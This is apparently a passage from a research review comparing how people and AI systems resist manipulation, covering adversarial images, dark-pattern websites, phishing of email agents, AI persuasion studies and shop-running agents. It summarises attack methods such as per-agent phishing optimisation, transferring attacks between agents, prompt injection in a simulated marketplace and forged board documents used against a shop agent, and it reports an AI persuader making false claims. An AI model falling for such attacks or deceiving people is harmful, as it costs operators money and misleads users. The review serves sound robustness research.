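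Salvatore and colleagues provide some evidence that people and networks differ. Starting from random noise, they altered images until a network assigned them to a particular class, such as cats, with at least 90% confidence. The resulting images varied in about 3,060 of 3,072 dimensions, whereas real photographs of a class varied in only about 20. The network therefore classifies a very wide range of images as cats, including some that look like pure noise to a person, and almost any image is close to one of them. Among 18 networks, the more robust ones had narrower ranges, but even the best were far from the human range. The method doesn't require attacking a human brain, but it tests what networks wrongly accept and can't show that people have no blind spots of their own.

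### Deceptive websites

Dark patterns are website designs that steer visitors into choices they didn't intend, such as a ticked box that adds insurance to an order. They are well suited to comparing people with agents, because both can use the same pages. Two experiments from late 2025 made this comparison and reached different conclusions. *DECEPTICON* (2025) recruited 200 people, who completed 1,600 tasks on generated and real pages, while *SusBench* (2025) compared 29 people with five agents.

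| Experiment | People steered | Agents steered |
|---|---|---|
| *DECEPTICON*, generated pages | 31.0% | Over 70% |
| *DECEPTICON*, real pages | 33.4% | Over 70% |
| *SusBench* | 32.5% | 31.7% to 37.6% |

The two experiments had almost the same results for people and differ mainly in their results for agents. They used different agents and different tricks, which could easily explain the difference. The best agent in SusBench, running on GPT-5, did slightly better than people, but a gap of 0.8 percentage points is too small to mean much with 29 participants. Matching people is still notable for an agent that, as far as the results show, had no special training for the test. Developers have since replaced all the leading models of 2025, and neither experiment shows how their successors would do.

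Matching human performance is not especially reassuring either. People who fall for a third of these tricks may lose a few pounds on unwanted insurance, but a company that runs an agent on a million orders would lose much more at the same rate.

### Phishing emails

Comparisons on phishing are less direct. *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface* (2026) cites studies in which 9% to 20% of people fell for simulated phishing, and reports that email agents failed more than 97% of the time in the worst configurations tested. But the researchers had searched for operator instructions that made the agents fail. The human figures come from other experiments, which used different emails and did not search for instructions that would make employees fail. The difference between the figures therefore does not measure how much worse agents are than people.

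Agents now appear to resist familiar attacks better than people do. In *AgentPhishing* (October 2026), six agents detected every phishing email from public collections and complied with none of the requests in them. People rarely do that well in phishing simulations, although no people took this test. The public emails are also old, and the models may have seen many of them in training.

The researchers then used an automated method called PhishOpt to adapt emails to each agent, which exposed weaknesses that the public emails had missed. Some failures were in recognising an email as phishing and others were in complying with its request, and the balance between the two varied from agent to agent. Employees face a similar threat when an attacker researches them before writing, but that attacker can't rehearse on an exact copy of the employee.

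Claims of authority work on some models, as they did in the restaurant phone scam. In the customer-support experiment by Basta and colleagues, the small model Ministral 3B changed accounts without valid verification in 58 of 672 conversations, and the user had claimed authority in 45 of those 58. Patience helped the restaurant caller, but repeating the same demand never got any of the seven models to break the rule in 1,260 conversations.

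### AI against expert persuaders

People's resistance also depends on who is trying to persuade them. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026, first released in June) compared AI systems with human persuaders in four experiments. In three of them, British participants rated a political position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI system, and rated it again. The comparison group chatted about something unrelated to politics.

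| Human persuaders | Shift they produced, in points | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters included four world champions. They had chosen the issues and researched them for about eight hours, and they could win £1,000. During coaching, they practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. None of the individual persuaders in the first two experiments beat the AI's average once the researchers allowed for chance.

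The AI's advantage seems to come from giving more information. It wrote 294 words per message, while the debaters wrote 54, and it made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to human length and speed, it made about 12 claims and only tied with the coached debaters. Participants were poor at noticing false claims. The share of claims that were false barely correlated (0.05) with whether participants thought their partner had lied, and false claims persuaded about as well as true ones. The models in Pradhan and Goley's experiments were similarly vulnerable to impossible statistics.

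In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Conversations with AI raised donations by about 21 pence, while those with canvassers who had worked for a fundraising firm raised them by about 7 pence. Five to ten months after the first three experiments, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The participants had also agreed to a conversation that typically lasted around 14 minutes, and few people would talk that long with a stranger who messaged them.

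In *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), 22 people chatted for a week with two partners they believed were human, one of which was an AI system. They trusted the AI more, and 46% complied when it asked them to carry out a task, compared with 18% when the human asked. The sample is too small for precise rates, but the result suggests that AI could help scammers who rely on building a long relationship with their victims.

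These experiments show that human resistance to persuasion is limited, but not whether AI systems resist it better, because nobody tested the models as targets of the same conversations. They also make it harder to treat human performance as a fixed standard. The phishing rates of 9% to 20% come from simulations, most of which didn't use AI to tailor attacks to each victim. If such attacks become common, more people will fall for them, and an AI system could then reach the human level without becoming more robust.

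### Shopkeepers and simulated markets

Laboratory tests usually last minutes, but an AI system doing a job has to deal with the same people for weeks. Anthropic tried this in 2025 with Project Vend, in which Claude ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office with help from Andon Labs, an AI safety company. Claude chose stock, set prices and talked to customers on Slack. The customers were users, but their interests conflicted with the shop owner's, which gave them some of the motives of a hostile third party.

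In the first version of the shop, which used Claude Sonnet 3.7, employees talked Claude into discount codes, lower prices and free goods, including a tungsten cube, and the shop lost money. When one employee pointed out that a staff discount made little sense when nearly all the customers were staff, Claude agreed and announced that it would end the discount, but within days it was offering discounts again. A human shopkeeper might also be generous to friendly colleagues, but would probably remember why they had decided to stop.

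In December 2025, Anthropic reported on a second phase, in which it gave the shop newer models, better records of stock and customers, and a second AI agent as manager. It also made Claude check costs and delivery times before quoting a price. The shop became mostly profitable, and Anthropic credited much of this to these procedures. The manager cut discounts, but it also approved far more requests for lenient treatment than it refused, perhaps because it ran on the same kind of model as the shopkeeper and had the same tendency to please.

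Journalists at the Wall Street Journal were harder on a similar machine in their newsroom than Anthropic's staff were on theirs. They persuaded it to give away its stock, and after it was given a manager, they used forged board documents to take away the manager's authority. The machine ended more than $1,000 in debt. A human employee might well have checked such documents with the owner, and a rule requiring that check would have protected the machine too.

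These trials had no human shopkeeper for comparison. They also introduced better models and better procedures together, so they can't show how much each contributed to the improvement. But they suggest that an AI system can benefit from the same institutional protections as a human employee.

Microsoft's Magentic Marketplace, also from 2025, made a more controlled comparison between models. Agents acting for customers bought services from agents acting for businesses, and some businesses used fake credentials, invented reviews or prompt injection. Claude Sonnet 4 resisted all of these. GPT-4o and two small open models were so vulnerable to prompt injection that the hostile businesses received all the payments. Many models also tended to accept the first offer, which rewards sellers for speed rather than quality even when all of them are honest.

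Microsoft simulated the entire marketplace and did not test people as customers. It still found large differences between models in use at the same time, so whether AI is more gullible than people depends heavily on the model.

### Larger models, longer reasoning and newer generations

Size alone doesn't reliably make a model robust. DECEPTICON found that dark patterns worked better on larger models. In the experiments by Basta and colleagues, Llama 3.3, with 70 billion parameters, gave up correct answers more often than a Ministral model with 3 billion. In 2024, FAR.AI found that larger language models weren't consistently more robust unless developers had trained them against attacks, but that they learned more from each example in that training.

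The evidence on reasoning time is mixed. OpenAI reported in January 2025 that giving its early reasoning models more time reduced the success rate of many but not all attacks, sometimes almost to zero. DECEPTICON found that dark patterns became more effective as agents reasoned more. Basta and colleagues found that GPT-6 Luna and Luna Pro, which reasons more, were about equally good at telling corrections from manipulation.

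These results may differ because the attacks work in different ways. More reasoning helps a model apply a rule it already has, such as ignoring instructions in a document. A dark pattern looks like a necessary step in the user's task, so an agent that reasons longer may become more likely to take that step. Nobody has tested this explanation directly, but if it is right, developers can't rely on longer reasoning as a general defence.

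The trend across generations is clearer for prompt injection. The newest models from Anthropic and OpenAI resist it much better than those from earlier in 2026, and their developers trained them specifically to do so. For adversarial images, no one has beaten the 2024 record on the main benchmark. This may be partly because researchers are less interested in the problem, since a better score on CIFAR-10 has little commercial value.

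Neither trend shows directly that machines are catching up with people. That would require repeating the same test on people and on each new generation of models, and the experiments above compared people with models only once. A model that fails half as often as its predecessor has improved, but it could still be well below the human level or already above it.

### Whether extra computing helps attackers or defenders more

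Bartoldson and colleagues estimated how far more computing could take adversarial training. They fitted the loss under attack with a formula that, for perfect training images, simplifies to

$$L=\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}+E,$$

where $N$ is the size of the model, $D$ is the number of training images and the other letters are constants. Larger models and more data shrink the first two terms, but $E$ remains. The formula predicts that accuracy under attack will level off near 90%, close to the estimated human level. Reaching that level would take about $10^{30}$ calculations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading chips of 2024. That is hundreds of millions of times as much as their record model used.

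An attack on one image needs only a few dozen gradient steps, which take very little computation by comparison. Bartoldson and colleagues found that the leaderboard's set of attacks, which takes much more computation, lowered accuracy by only about one percentage point more than a simple 40-step attack. When there is a fixed limit on how much the image can be changed, extra computation soon brings little benefit to either attacker or defender, and the network stays well below the human level. Real attackers, however, don't have to keep to that limit.

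Text has no such bound, and attackers may gain more there. In FAR.AI's 2024 experiments, attacks on language models succeeded steadily more often as the attacker used more compute, and these gains outpaced those from adversarial training in every model tested. However, the trend suggested that defenders might eventually get the advantage with large enough models. The models were small and are now old, so this is weak evidence about current systems. The Go experiments suggest a similar difficulty for defenders, since most of the defenders' computing went into finding the attacks.

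An attack developed against one system can also work on others. AgentPhishing took emails that PhishOpt had developed against one agent and tested them on others, including nine that had not been used to develop any of the attacks. Some agents were much more vulnerable than others. An attacker could therefore develop emails against a cheap agent and then look for competing agents that are vulnerable to them.

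Developers can reuse their work too, because one round of training protects every copy of a model. They also have the weights and can attack a new model before anyone else has access to it, as OpenAI did with GPT-Red. But once the model is released, outsiders can keep searching for attacks for as long as it stays in use, with software that improves while the model's weights stay the same.
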